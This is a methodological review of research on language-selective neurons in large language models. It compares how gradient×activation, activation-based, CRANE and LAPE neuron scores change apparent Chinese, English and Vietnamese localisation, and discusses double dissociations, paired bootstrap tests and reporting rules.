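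In the table for the first score, English passes this column test because it loses 3 nats when the English neurons are off and only 1 when the Chinese neurons are off. The English neurons therefore matter more to English than the Chinese neurons do, and it would be misleading to report that English is not localised, even though the English neurons are not dedicated to English.

Comparing columns also guards against a false double dissociation. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) presents an argument, credited to Tim Shallice, about two imaginary patients who have lost different amounts of the same mental resource. Performance on the first task falls in proportion to the loss. Performance on the second hardly changes until about 30% of the resource is gone, then drops steeply. A patient who has lost 25% does better on the second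 task, while a patient who has lost 70% does better on the first. This looks like a double dissociation, even though both tasks depend on the same resource.

The same thing could happen with language neurons.

| | Chinese text | English text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese neurons ablated | 5 | 4 |
| English neurons ablated | 0.5 | 1 |

Both selectivities are positive, at 1 and 0.5, but ablating the Chinese neurons damages both languages far more than ablating the English neurons does. This difference in overall disruption could explain the positive selectivities if English is more sensitive to mild disruption and Chinese to severe disruption. Because the interaction crosses over between the rows, no change of scale applied equally to both languages would remove it, though it might disappear if the two languages' losses respond differently to disruption.

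*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* avoids this problem by defining a double dissociation by columns, which means comparing each measure only with itself. It proves that a single underlying quantity cannot produce this kind of double dissociation if both measures rise with that quantity. For example, if damage to Chinese and damage to English both rose with general disruption, the more disruptive ablation would damage both languages more, so it could not damage Chinese more but English less.

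The column test has a weakness too. The two column differences, D(zh, zh) − D(en, zh) and D(en, en) − D(zh, en), also add up to the interaction, but subtracting the second from the first gives the total damage from the Chinese neurons minus the total damage from the English neurons. The column comparison therefore mixes localisation with the strength of the neuron sets, just as the usual asymmetry mixes dedication with the fragility of the languages. If the score selects only weak English neurons, English can fail the column test even though the model has strong ones that the score missed.

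A larger experiment could use state-trace analysis, a method from psychology that plots one measure against another over many conditions. A researcher could ablate each set of language neurons at several budgets and plot the damage to Chinese against the damage to English. General disruption could explain the results if all the points lie on one rising curve, but not if the Chinese and English sets clearly follow different curves. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many well-known dissociations in psychology disappeared when researchers used this analysis.

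Even a double dissociation that passes both tests does not prove that a model has separate Chinese and English components. Davies argues that separate components are at most the best explanation of such a result, although Teuber called double dissociation conclusive proof. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that double dissociations can also arise in distributed systems without clearly separable parts, such as artificial neural networks, which include language models.

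### Testing the difference

Damage figures come from a sample of sentences, so an asymmetry may be due to chance. Checking this requires a significance test on the difference between the two selectivities. It is a mistake to test each selectivity separately and conclude that the languages differ because only one is significant. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, identified 157 articles in leading journals where this mistake was possible and found it in 79 of them.

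Suppose the Chinese selectivity is 1.0 and the English selectivity is 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 1.8 for Chinese, which excludes zero, and −0.2 to 1.4 for English, which includes it. If the errors are independent, the interval for the asymmetry of 0.4 is about −0.7 to 1.5, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a moderate difference in favour of English. Wu and colleagues count the models in which each selectivity is significant, but this does not test the asymmetry.

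A paired bootstrap tests the asymmetry directly. It repeatedly resamples the test sentences to estimate how much the result would vary with a different set of sentences.

1. For each parallel sentence pair i, measure all four damages, d_i(s, t), as totals for the sentence.
2. Calculate the pair's asymmetry, a_i = d_i(zh, zh) + d_i(en, zh) − d_i(zh, en) − d_i(en, en). The average of these values is the asymmetry per sentence.
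3. Draw as many pairs as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all. Keep each pair's four damages together.
4. Average a_i over the drawn pairs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

If the interval excludes zero, chance variation between sentences is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry. The same draws can also provide intervals for the interaction and the column differences. For damage per token, the researcher should divide the total loss in each draw by the total token count in that draw.

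Keeping the pairs together matters because the two selectivities are computed from the same sentences. If one Chinese sentence is unusually sensitive to ablation, both ablations will degrade the model's performance on it more, which raises the Chinese selectivity and lowers the English one. An extreme example with three sentence pairs shows the effect.

| Sentence pair | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | Interaction | Asymmetry |
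|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The interaction has a standard deviation of 0, and the asymmetry has a standard deviation of 4, twice that of either selectivity. Treating the selectivities as independent would incorrectly give both the interaction and the asymmetry a standard deviation of about 2.8.

Wu and colleagues bootstrapped each selectivity and then combined the two confidence intervals in quadrature, taking the square root of the sum of their squared widths. This method assumes the two estimates are independent, but both came from the same 12 test sentences per language. If those sentences behaved like the ones in the table, the method made the intervals for the interaction wider than necessary, and it would make an interval for the asymmetry too narrow.

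With only a dozen pairs, the bootstrap can easily understate the uncertainty. It also treats the selected neurons as fixed, so it does not show how the result would change if the researcher had selected them on different texts. To include that variation, the researcher would have to resample the selection texts as well, rank the neurons again and repeat the ablations.

If the asymmetry is significant with gradient×activation but not with an activation-based score, the two results may still be compatible, so the difference between methods also needs a direct test. The researcher can calculate a_i with both methods for every sentence pair, subtract one from the other and bootstrap the difference. For the two score tables above, the difference is 4 − (−2.5) = 6.5 nats per token, and its confidence interval would show whether the choice of score changed the result.

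## The Chinese and English case in 17 models

Wu and colleagues compared Chinese and English neurons in 17 models for an August 2026 preprint that audits several claims that language models resemble brains. One of these claims is that ablating language neurons produces a double dissociation, as brain injuries sometimes do. With gradient×activation, they found selective Chinese neurons in every model but selective English neurons in only five. When they repeated the comparison in nine of the models with an activation-based score, the counts for the two languages were equal. The abstract says that the asymmetry "reverses", but the published counts show only that it disappears.

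### How they ran the experiment

The models came from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma) and had 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The texts were 44 pairs of everyday sentences in Chinese and English, such as "The weather is lovely today, let's take a walk in the park". Wu and colleagues used 32 of the pairs to select neurons and the other 12 to measure damage.

They scored each neuron by the average absolute value of gradient×activation. They then set the top-ranked neurons for each language to zero and compared the change in loss on the test sentences with the change after zeroing the same number of random neurons. They tried zeroing 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of neurons, or roughly 230 to 4,600 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They resampled the test sentences 3,000 times to get confidence intervals.

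The design is careful in that the selection and test texts are separate, the sentences are translations of each other, and the budget varies. Its weak point is the small test set. If the other sentences are about as long as the one above, the English half has around 150 words, while Tang and colleagues tested on a million tokens per language.

### Results with gradient×activation

Chinese selectivity was significantly positive in all 17 models. English selectivity was significantly positive in only five (Qwen3-0.6B, Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B), so only these five showed a full double dissociation. In the other 12, the confidence interval for English selectivity included zero. The table gives both selectivities for seven of the 17 models, in nats, and the last two columns give their sum and difference.

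| Model | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | English significant? | Interaction | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.3 | +0.7 | Yes | 4.0 | +2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.8 | −0.7 | No | 9.1 | +10.5 |
| Ministral-8B | +6.8 | +1.1 | Yes | 7.9 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.0 | +0.1 | No | 1.1 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +3.7 | Yes | 6.5 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +8.8 | −4.2 | No | 4.6 | +13.0 |
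| Qwen2.5-72B | +2.3 | +0.5 | Yes | 2.8 | +1.8 |

The Chinese effects are very large. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the Chinese neurons raised the average loss by 10.7 nats on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. The increase on the Chinese sentence means that the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 44,000. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of 11.8 nats. The loss on the Chinese sentence after ablation was probably higher than that, which suggests that the model was confidently predicting other tokens. It may have switched to another language, but we can't determine this from the loss alone.

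Chinese selectivity also depends strongly on the model family. It is between 1.0 and 3.3 in the seven Qwen models and between 4.6 and 9.8 in the other ten. A researcher who had used the same score and sentences but tested only Qwen3-32B would have found slightly higher selectivity for English than for Chinese.

The interaction was significantly positive in all 17 models, but it is the sum of a Chinese estimate and an English one, and the Chinese estimate usually contributes most of it. In seven models, including all four Llamas, the English estimate is negative, meaning that ablating the English neurons hurt Chinese more than English on these sentences. These estimates don't support Wu and colleagues' reading that ablation hurts the targeted language more than the other one "everywhere".

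They also report that the Chinese effect was stable across the range of budgets. They don't claim this for English, where it would help most because backup neurons could hide an effect at small budgets.

### Does the asymmetry reverse?

For nine of the models, Wu and colleagues selected the neurons again, this time by the difference in each neuron's peak activation between the two languages, averaged over the texts. Chinese selectivity was significant in seven of the nine models and no longer significant in two Qwen models. English selectivity was also significant in seven.

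Seven against seven is parity, although the paper says that the asymmetry "flips". English did gain at least two models, while Chinese lost two. All nine models had passed the Chinese test before, and at most five of them had passed the English one, since only five of the 17 did.

If "significant" means significantly positive here, as it does elsewhere in the paper, at least five of the nine models passed both tests, because 7 + 7 − 9 = 5. On that reading, the activation-based ranking produced a double dissociation in more than half of the models, compared with 5 of 17 for gradient×activation. A reader who saw only the activation-based results might well conclude that the double dissociation is fairly robust.

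Counts of significant results don't show which language is more selective. A model with a Chinese selectivity of 4 and an English selectivity of 1, both significant, adds one to each count, and so does a model with those values swapped. Equal counts of seven are therefore compatible with a smaller Chinese advantage, no advantage, or a real reversal.

We would need both selectivities for each of the nine models under both rankings to call it a reversal, along with a confidence interval for each asymmetry that keeps the sentence pairs together. A model's asymmetry reverses if it is significantly positive with gradient×activation and significantly negative with the activation difference. If the interval for the activation difference includes zero, we can say only that the Chinese advantage was no longer detectable. Wu and colleagues say they have released their code, sentences and the results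 behind every figure, so other researchers should be able to do this calculation.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows a clearer reversal because it reports figures for each language. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, replacing the activations of LAPE's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 8.0 points in Chinese and 0.4 in English. With the study's own selection of neurons, accuracy fell by 12.0 points in English and rose by 0.4 in Chinese. The loss in Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically for many languages, showed the same reversal. It rose by 0.17 nats in Chinese and 0.004 in English with LAPE's neurons, and by 0.25 and 1.84 with the study's own. These figures cover only the damage to each language from its own neurons, and the sets of neurons differ in size, but they do show which language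 was harmed more in each case.

### Neurons that fire without affecting predictions

Wu and colleagues explain the change by saying that a neuron can fire strongly for a language even when the model's predictions don't depend on that neuron. An activation-based score would select such neurons, but gradient×activation would not.

If this were the only explanation, ablating neurons ranked by activation would do less damage, and both selectivities would move towards zero. That fits the two Qwen models that lost their Chinese effect, especially since Chinese selectivity was already low in the Qwen family.

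The distribution-aware study also offers some outside support. In it, zeroing the 715 neurons that LAPE picked for Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B raised the Chinese loss by only 0.28 nats, whereas Wu and colleagues found a Chinese selectivity of 9.8 nats in the same model. The 715 neurons are about 0.16% of the model's total, well within the range of budgets over which their effect was stable. The two studies used different texts, and LAPE isn't the activation-based score Wu and colleagues used, but neither difference seems likely to explain a gap that large.

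The explanation doesn't fit the English results, though. If the activation-based score had selected neurons that fire for English without affecting predictions, ablating them should have given fewer significant English results, but it gave more.

It could still hold, because significance depends on how consistent an effect is as well as on its size. Perhaps ablating the English neurons chosen by activation raised the English loss by only 0.2 nats, but did so on nearly every sentence, while ablating those chosen by gradient×activation did large and erratic damage to both languages. Then only the first set would pass the significance test. The size of the English selectivities under the activation ranking would show whether this happened.

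### English neurons that serve every language

Another possibility is that gradient×activation finds neurons that do matter for English but also matter for Chinese. Ablating them would damage both languages, so English selectivity would be near zero or negative. Ranking by activation difference would exclude many of them, because a neuron that is equally active in both languages has a difference of zero. Ablating the English neurons selected this way would harm Chinese less, so English selectivity would rise. Of the explanations considered here, only this one directly predicts the English gains.

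Such shared neurons certainly exist. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for them in 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They used an effect-based score like PLND to find the neurons that matter for each of six languages, then separated those that matter for all six from the rest. Each group made up very roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Deactivating either group badly damaged the models, while deactivating equally many random neurons barely changed perplexity. In newer models, the shared neurons tended to do more damage per neuron relative to the others. (By their formula the "exclusive" group can include neurons that matter for up to five of the six languages, so the line between the groups is less sharp than the name suggests.)

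The score that Wu and colleagues used can easily pick up neurons of this kind. Shilov and colleagues, who also take the absolute value of activation times gradient, found 17 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. They treated these "always on" neurons separately, because researchers can learn little about any particular computation from neurons that rank highly on so many prompts. Seventeen is small next to a budget of 230, but a few such neurons could do a lot of damage. Ranking by the English score alone would include them in the English set, while subtracting the Chinese score would remove those with equal effects on both languages.

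Shared neurons explain an asymmetry only if they are more common in the English set than in the Chinese one. That would happen if Chinese had enough powerful neurons of its own to fill most of the budget and English did not. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* gives some evidence for this, because the neurons it found with English prompts also mattered for facts in other languages. But it didn't repeat the search with Chinese prompts, so we don't know whether neurons found that way would be less general.

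The English row of the damage table would test this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's English selectivity of −0.7 could come from heavy damage to both languages or from slight damage to both, and slight damage would mean that the search for English neurons had failed. Slight damage to both looks unlikely in Llama-3.1-70B, because a selectivity of −4.2 means at least 4.2 nats of damage to Chinese, unless ablating the English neurons made the model better at English.

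### A more fragile Chinese loss

Perhaps the models predict Chinese less robustly, so any serious ablation hurts Chinese more. This would raise Chinese selectivity and lower English selectivity, as in the Llama models. It would also fit the difference between families, since the Qwen models have probably learned Chinese well, which should make their Chinese predictions harder to disrupt. But the same pattern could arise if a model with less Chinese training relied on fewer neurons for Chinese, which would be localisation in the ordinary sense.

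Fragility alone would make every ablation hurt Chinese more than English, so it can't explain why English selectivity is positive in five models with the first ranking and in seven of nine with the second.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese would also have to be about 21 times as fragile as English, because the Chinese sentence in the example above lost 10.7 nats and the English one 0.5. The distribution-aware study provides a rough check, because it also shifted the activations of random neurons in this model. Shifting 188 of them raised the English loss by 0.010 nats, or about 0.00005 per neuron. Shifting 27 by a similar amount raised the Chinese loss by 0.001 nats, or about 0.00004 per neuron. These effects are tiny, and the Chinese figure has only one significant digit, but there is no sign of a 21-fold difference.

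Wu and colleagues' own random control probably does too little damage to settle the question.

### Twelve test sentences

Some of the variation in the English results may be noise. English selectivity is +3.7 in Qwen3-32B, +0.5 in Qwen2.5-72B and −4.2 in Llama-3.1-70B, with no obvious pattern by size. Wu and colleagues call these results erratic and attribute them to differences between models rather than to scale. The precision of the estimates also varies. An English selectivity of +0.3 is significant in Gemma-2-27B, while −4.2 in Llama-3.1-70B is not, so the interval around the Llama estimate must extend at least 4.2 nats above it.

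The two most extreme English values also come from models that Wu and colleagues ran at reduced numerical precision to save memory. To check the effect, they ran Qwen3-32B at two levels of precision and got nearly identical results, but they report this comparison for their steering experiment, not for the one on language neurons.

Noise is a poor explanation for the Chinese result, which points the same way in every model, and it probably doesn't fully explain the English result either. If English selectivity were zero in every model, we would expect about 0.4 of the 17 models to be significantly positive by chance, but five were. This calculation assumes that the intervals are accurate and the models independent. With only 12 sentences, the intervals may well be too narrow, and an unusual sentence could affect many models in the same way. The agreement among all 17 models is strong evidence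 that the Chinese effect holds across models, but because so few sentences were tested, it is much weaker evidence that the effect would hold for other kinds of text.

A true selectivity of half a nat could easily go undetected in many of the 12 models without a significant English effect, so these results don't show that English has no selective neurons.

### Two languages and a baseline of zero

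Wu and colleagues suggest strengthening the result with larger test sets and mean ablation. Mean ablation could matter a lot for English. In all three models where the distribution-aware study compared it with zeroing, zeroing the study's English neurons did almost no damage to English, while setting them to their average in other languages did between 0.5 and 1.5 nats of damage. Gradient×activation would also give most of these neurons low scores, so the experiment would tend to miss them in both the attribution and the ablation steps.

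If an experiment compares only Chinese and English, a neuron that fires for every language except English looks exactly like a Chinese neuron, and so does one that fires for both Chinese and Japanese. The distribution-aware study found that about 93% of the neurons it assigned to Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B were also assigned to at least one other language, usually Japanese. "Chinese-selective" in the audit therefore means more important for Chinese than for English, and some of these neurons may respond to the script rather than the language.

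### What holds under both rankings

Wu and colleagues conclude that only their weakest claim, that "some language-specific structure is localizable in most models", holds when the attribution method changes. The counts support this claim. With the activation-based ranking, at least seven of the nine models were significantly selective for one language or the other, and with gradient×activation all 17 were. The ablations in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, which sorted neurons differently, also fit this claim.

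The results also seem to support the somewhat stronger claim that most of the models tested have neurons that matter more for Chinese than for English, whichever of the two scores the researcher uses. Chinese selectivity was significant in every model under the first ranking, so the seven models where it was significant under the second showed it under both.

The claim that English has no selective neurons fits most models when neurons are ranked by gradient×activation, but not under the other ranking. Whether English is *more* selective than Chinese under that other ranking is unknown, because no one has yet compared the two selectivities within each model.

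## English, Chinese and Vietnamese neurons in Llama 2

The gradient×activation results of Wu and colleagues for 17 models favour Chinese, but CRANE, another effect-based score, favours English in LLaMA-2 7B. On multiple-choice tests, the English neurons that Le and Li found with CRANE look far more language-specific than the Chinese ones, while LAPE puts Chinese slightly ahead. In the published tables, the order also changes with the test and with the unit of damage, which raises doubt about whether this is a second case of the scoring method reversing the order of two languages.

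### How CRANE selects neurons

The procedure has four steps.

1. **Relevance.** Le and Li run texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese through the model. AttnLRP, the relevance-propagation method, then gives each feed-forward neuron one relevance value per text.
2. **Kurtosis.** For each neuron and language, they compute the kurtosis of these values over all the texts. If R is the relevance, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation, kurtosis is the average of (R − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴.
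3. **Selection.** They normalise the kurtosis values within each layer and select the neurons that exceed a threshold for the target language.
4. **Masking.** They set the selected neurons to zero and test the model in all three languages.

Kurtosis is high when a neuron's relevance on a few texts is far from its average. A neuron whose relevance follows a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. One with zero relevance on 99 texts and nonzero relevance on the hundredth has a kurtosis of 98.

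This is an odd way to look for neurons that a language needs, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, which discards the size of the relevance values estimated in step 1. The neuron in the second example scores 98 whether its one relevance value is 0.001 or 10, while a neuron that contributes heavily and steadily to every Chinese text scores about 3. CRANE therefore starts from an effect-based score but ranks neurons by how unevenly their effects are spread over texts. Le and Li say that they use kurtosis only to pick candidates and rely on the masking experiment to test whether the model needs them. They also list the reliance on kurtosis as a limitation.

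It is unclear how they compare languages in step 3. Their plot marks neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others, but the selection line in their algorithm uses only the target language. If they followed the algorithm, the same neuron could easily end up in both the English and the Vietnamese set.

### The LangSpec-F1 score

Le and Li summarise each masking experiment with a score called LangSpec-F1. It combines two fractions:

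precision = drop in the target language / (drop in the target language + largest drop in any other language)

recall = drop in the target language / original score in the target language

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An improvement in accuracy counts as a drop of zero. For example, masking CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 0.149 from 0.372, and the largest drop in another language was 0.106, in English. These results give a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.40 and a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47.

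LangSpec-F1 can be positive even when another language loses more performance than the target language. If the other language loses twice as much, precision is still one third, but selectivity is negative.

The score's ceiling also differs by language. Recall divides by the full original accuracy, including the 25% the model would get by guessing on four-option tests. A mask that reduced English accuracy to chance and left the other languages unchanged would score 0.62. Equivalent masks for Vietnamese and Chinese would score 0.49 and 0.44, because the model's original accuracy in those languages is closer to chance.

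### Results on the understanding tests

Le and Li tested English with MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and Chinese with C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese. For Vietnamese they used Belebele, which asks questions about short passages. They compared CRANE with LAPE and with random masking. They state that all three had the same neuron budget, but don't say how large it was.

The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The model originally scored 45.8% in English, 34.7% in Chinese and 37.2% in Vietnamese.

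| Neurons masked | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.475 |
| LAPE, English | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.000 |
| Random, control for English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.127 |
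| Random, control for Chinese | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.153 |
| Random, control for Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.060 |

Le and Li conclude that language neurons are selective but not exclusive. Masking a language's neurons hurts that language more than others, but those neurons also take part in processing other languages. Le and Li call this pattern "asymmetric", referring to the larger loss in the target language. They don't mean that one language's neurons are more selective than another's.

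The Vietnamese row supports them well. Masking the Vietnamese neurons brought Vietnamese accuracy down to 22.3%, no better than guessing, and hurt Vietnamese more than any other mask did. The English row is less convincing because English hardly depended more on its own neurons than on the Vietnamese ones. Masking CRANE's English neurons lowered English accuracy by 11.0 points, and masking its Vietnamese neurons lowered it by 10.6. The two masks also lowered Chinese accuracy by similar amounts (6.7 and 6.5 points). Perhaps the two sets overlap heavily, or both contain neurons that every language needs.

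### English and Chinese change places

Le and Li use these scores to compare methods, not languages. The language comparisons below are new calculations from their published figures.

English scores higher than Chinese with CRANE (0.333 versus 0.078) but lower with LAPE (0.001 versus 0.034).

The evidence for the LAPE half of this reversal is weak. The Chinese accuracies all fit a test of 1,346 questions, which is the size of C-Eval's validation set. If that was the test, the model got eight fewer Chinese questions right with LAPE's Chinese neurons masked, and 16 fewer with LAPE's English neurons masked. Differences this small can easily be noise, because an ablation changes many answers in both directions. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, masking LAPE's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B turned 392 correct Belebele answers into wrong ones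 and 219 wrong answers into correct ones, out of 6,300. If a tenth of the C-Eval answers flipped at random, the net change would usually stay within about 23 questions, or 1.7 points, in either direction.

LAPE's neurons also did less damage to English than random neurons, 0.03 points against 3.3. That is strange if the budgets really were equal. One possible reason is that LAPE avoids neurons active in every language, while a large random sample will include some.

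The CRANE half rests on larger effects, but it mostly reflects a failure to find Chinese neurons. Masking the neurons CRANE selected for Chinese lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, English by 2.1 and Vietnamese by 3.8. By the same rough estimate of noise, even the 1.6-point drop (21 questions) might be chance. Masking any of the three random sets lowered the Chinese score more than masking CRANE's Chinese neurons did, and the random control for Chinese has about twice their LangSpec-F1. CRANE's ranking therefore did not find the neurons that C-Eval depends on, so these figures don't show that Chinese is less localised than English in this model.

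### A different test changes the order again

Le and Li also had the model answer open questions, following a protocol that Tang and colleagues used for LAPE. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated each answer from 1 to 10. Le and Li then masked the same neurons in LLaMA-2 7B Chat, a version of the model trained further for conversation. The table gives LangSpec-F1 for CRANE, then for LAPE.

| Model and test | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
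|---|---|---|---|
| Base, understanding | 0.333 / 0.001 | 0.078 / 0.034 | 0.475 / 0.000 |
| Base, open questions | 0.534 / 0.106 | 0.458 / 0.000 | 0.132 / 0.000 |
| Chat, understanding | 0.107 / 0.000 | 0.015 / 0.025 | 0.432 / 0.000 |
| Chat, open questions | 0.296 / 0.011 | 0.152 / 0.029 | 0.398 / 0.000 |

In CRANE's scores for the base model, Vietnamese ranks first on the understanding tests and last on the open questions, while Chinese moves from far behind English to just behind it. The neurons and the model are the same, so only the change of test can have caused these shifts.

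Masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered the average rating of Vietnamese answers by only 0.21, partly because the base model already answered badly. Its Vietnamese answers averaged 1.93 on a scale that starts at 1, so they could lose at most 0.93 points. The low starting point isn't the whole explanation, since masking the English neurons lowered the Vietnamese average by 0.40 and masking the Chinese neurons lowered it by 0.34. The ratings are also noisy. Masking LAPE's Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese average by 0.33, and masking its Chinese neurons raised the Chinese average by 0.30, so a drop of 0.21 is weak evidence of an effect.

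Those increases are also surprising because masking LAPE's neurons clearly harmed the targeted language in Tang and colleagues' tests. The Vietnamese rating of LLaMA-2 70B's answers, for example, fell from 3.70 to 2.74. Perplexity in the targeted language also rose in LLaMA-2 7B, the model Le and Li used. Judging only by Le and Li's tables, LAPE's neurons seem to do almost nothing in this model. The low starting scores may hide the neurons' effect, or Le and Li may have masked too few of them.

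Random sets also behaved unpredictably on the open questions. The random control for Vietnamese cut the average *Chinese* rating from 2.37 to 1.43, slightly more than CRANE's Chinese neurons did. Scored as Chinese neurons, that random set has a LangSpec-F1 of 0.49, compared with CRANE's 0.46. The published LangSpec-F1 values for the random sets on this test don't quite match the formula, so those rows may contain an error. With only one random set per language, we can't tell how often this would happen.

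In the chat model, masking any of the three CRANE neuron sets hurt Vietnamese more than English or Chinese on both kinds of test. For example, masking the English neurons lowered the ratings by 2.0 in English, 2.4 in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese. These results seem to show that the model's Vietnamese is easily disrupted, more than that CRANE found neurons specific to Vietnamese. Across both models and both tests, the intended language lost the most points in only six of CRANE's 12 masking experiments, and four of those six were on the base model. "Selective but not exclusive" is therefore a fair description of only some of these results.

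### The same drop in three units

Whether CRANE's English neurons are selective for English at all depends on how one measures the damage from masking them. The table shows how masking them affects accuracy on the understanding tests. Its last row counts only accuracy above 25%, the score expected from guessing.

| Damage from masking the English neurons | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
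| Percentage points | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Share of original accuracy | 23.9% | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Share of the margin above chance | 53% | 69% | 75% |

English accuracy drops the most in percentage points. Relative to the original accuracy, the drops for English and Vietnamese are nearly the same. As a share of the margin above chance, English has the smallest drop, because its original margin was 21 points, compared with 10 for Chinese and 12 for Vietnamese.

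The comparison between scores is no more stable. Here is the asymmetry between Chinese and English for each way of choosing neurons, calculated from the two-by-two part of the damage table. Positive figures favour Chinese.

| Neurons masked | Asymmetry in percentage points | Asymmetry in shares of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| CRANE | −4.8 | +22 |
| LAPE | +1.9 | +19 |
| Random | +0.6 | +36 |

CRANE favours English and LAPE favours Chinese when effects are measured in percentage points, but both favour Chinese by about the same amount when effects are measured as shares of the margin. The interaction for CRANE also changes sign, from +3.7 points to −10% of the margin.

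The margin above chance is also a flawed unit. In the last column, random neurons give the largest asymmetry, which can't be due to Chinese neurons. The C-Eval score starts so close to chance that losing three points removes nearly a third of its margin, so almost any damage will look severe. Percentage points have the opposite flaw, because English has twice as far to fall.

LangSpec-F1 is less sensitive to this choice. When it is recalculated from shares of the margin, English still scores higher than Chinese for CRANE, at 0.46 against 0.22. But this is because heavy damage to the target language raises the score, even when the other languages are damaged more.

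### Compared with a test designed for the purpose

The exams differed between languages, so English may seem to suffer more than Vietnamese only because recalling facts suffers more than reading a passage. The distribution-aware study avoided this problem by giving Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B the same 900 Belebele questions in seven languages. The researchers then mean-ablated one language's neurons at a time and measured how many percentage points the score in that language fell.

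| Model | LAPE (English / Chinese) | Distribution-aware, one language only (English / Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 / 3.3 | 6.6 / 0.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.1 / 1.8 | 3.2 / −0.2 |

The order of English and Chinese reverses in both models, this time on the same exam. On Llama-3.1-8B, masking the distribution-aware neurons removed an average of 22% of their own language's margin above chance and never lowered another language by more than 2.4 points. Masking CRANE's English neurons lowered Vietnamese by 9.1 points. This is better evidence than Le and Li's tables that the choice of score can change which language looks localised. However, the neuron sets were very unequal in size, and both scores are activation-based.

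Wu and colleagues' gradient×activation results favour Chinese, while CRANE's relevance-propagation scores favour English, even though both methods are effect-based. The results therefore don't support a general rule that effect-based scores find Chinese neurons and activation-based scores find English ones. The way neurons are ranked, such as by the kurtosis of their relevance instead of its average, may matter as much as the family of method. The two studies also use different models, texts and measures of damage, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

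Wu and colleagues' rules for their steering experiments include comparable units across models, confidence intervals, and a comparison with chance. Le and Li's comparison has no common unit across languages and no confidence intervals. It uses only one random set per language and two versions of a single model, base and chat. It was a reasonable way to test whether CRANE's neurons matter more than LAPE's, and on most of these tests they clearly do. To find out whether English neurons are more selective than Chinese ones, a researcher would have to run both scores at the same stated budgets on parallel text and test the difference directly.

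## Reporting whether a finding survives a change of method

There is no agreed standard for showing whether a result depends on the method used, either in research on language neurons or in mechanistic interpretability, the wider study of how neural networks compute their outputs. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same mechanism in contradictory ways. A third study later concluded that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. The paper calls for a public platform where researchers can post replications and criticisms and gradually turn them into guidelines. The guidelines it gives as examples are general, such as reporting negative cases and running a method on data where it should find nothing.

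Other recent studies offer more specific rules and measurements. None is a standard for language neurons, but researchers can adapt many of them.

### Four rules from the 17-model audit

Wu and colleagues found a Chinese advantage that did not hold under a second score. They set out four rules for their audit and worded two of them for steering experiments, which push a model towards a concept such as Paris by adding a vector to its activations. The last column of the table adapts all four rules to ablation.

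| Rule | In the audit | For language neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out selection | Choose neurons, directions and settings on one part of the data and score them on another | Choose neurons and budgets on some sentences and measure damage on others |
| Comparable units | Scale the added vector to the size of the model's activations | Use equal budgets and the same ablation type, and measure damage per parallel sentence |
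| Specificity controls | The Paris vector must favour Paris over Tokyo, the Tokyo vector must do the reverse, and random vectors must do neither | Chinese neurons must hurt Chinese more, English neurons must hurt English more, and random neurons must not reproduce this pattern |
| Nulls and intervals | Compare with shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and give confidence intervals | Compare with made-up languages, and give an interval for the asymmetry |

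The steering experiments show why the rules matter. Larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer in a simple version of the experiment, but the same raw strength changed the activations by 12% to 27% of their size, depending on the model. After Wu and colleagues scaled the vectors and chose the settings on separate concepts, they found no significant trend with model size, although their interval does not rule out a moderate one.

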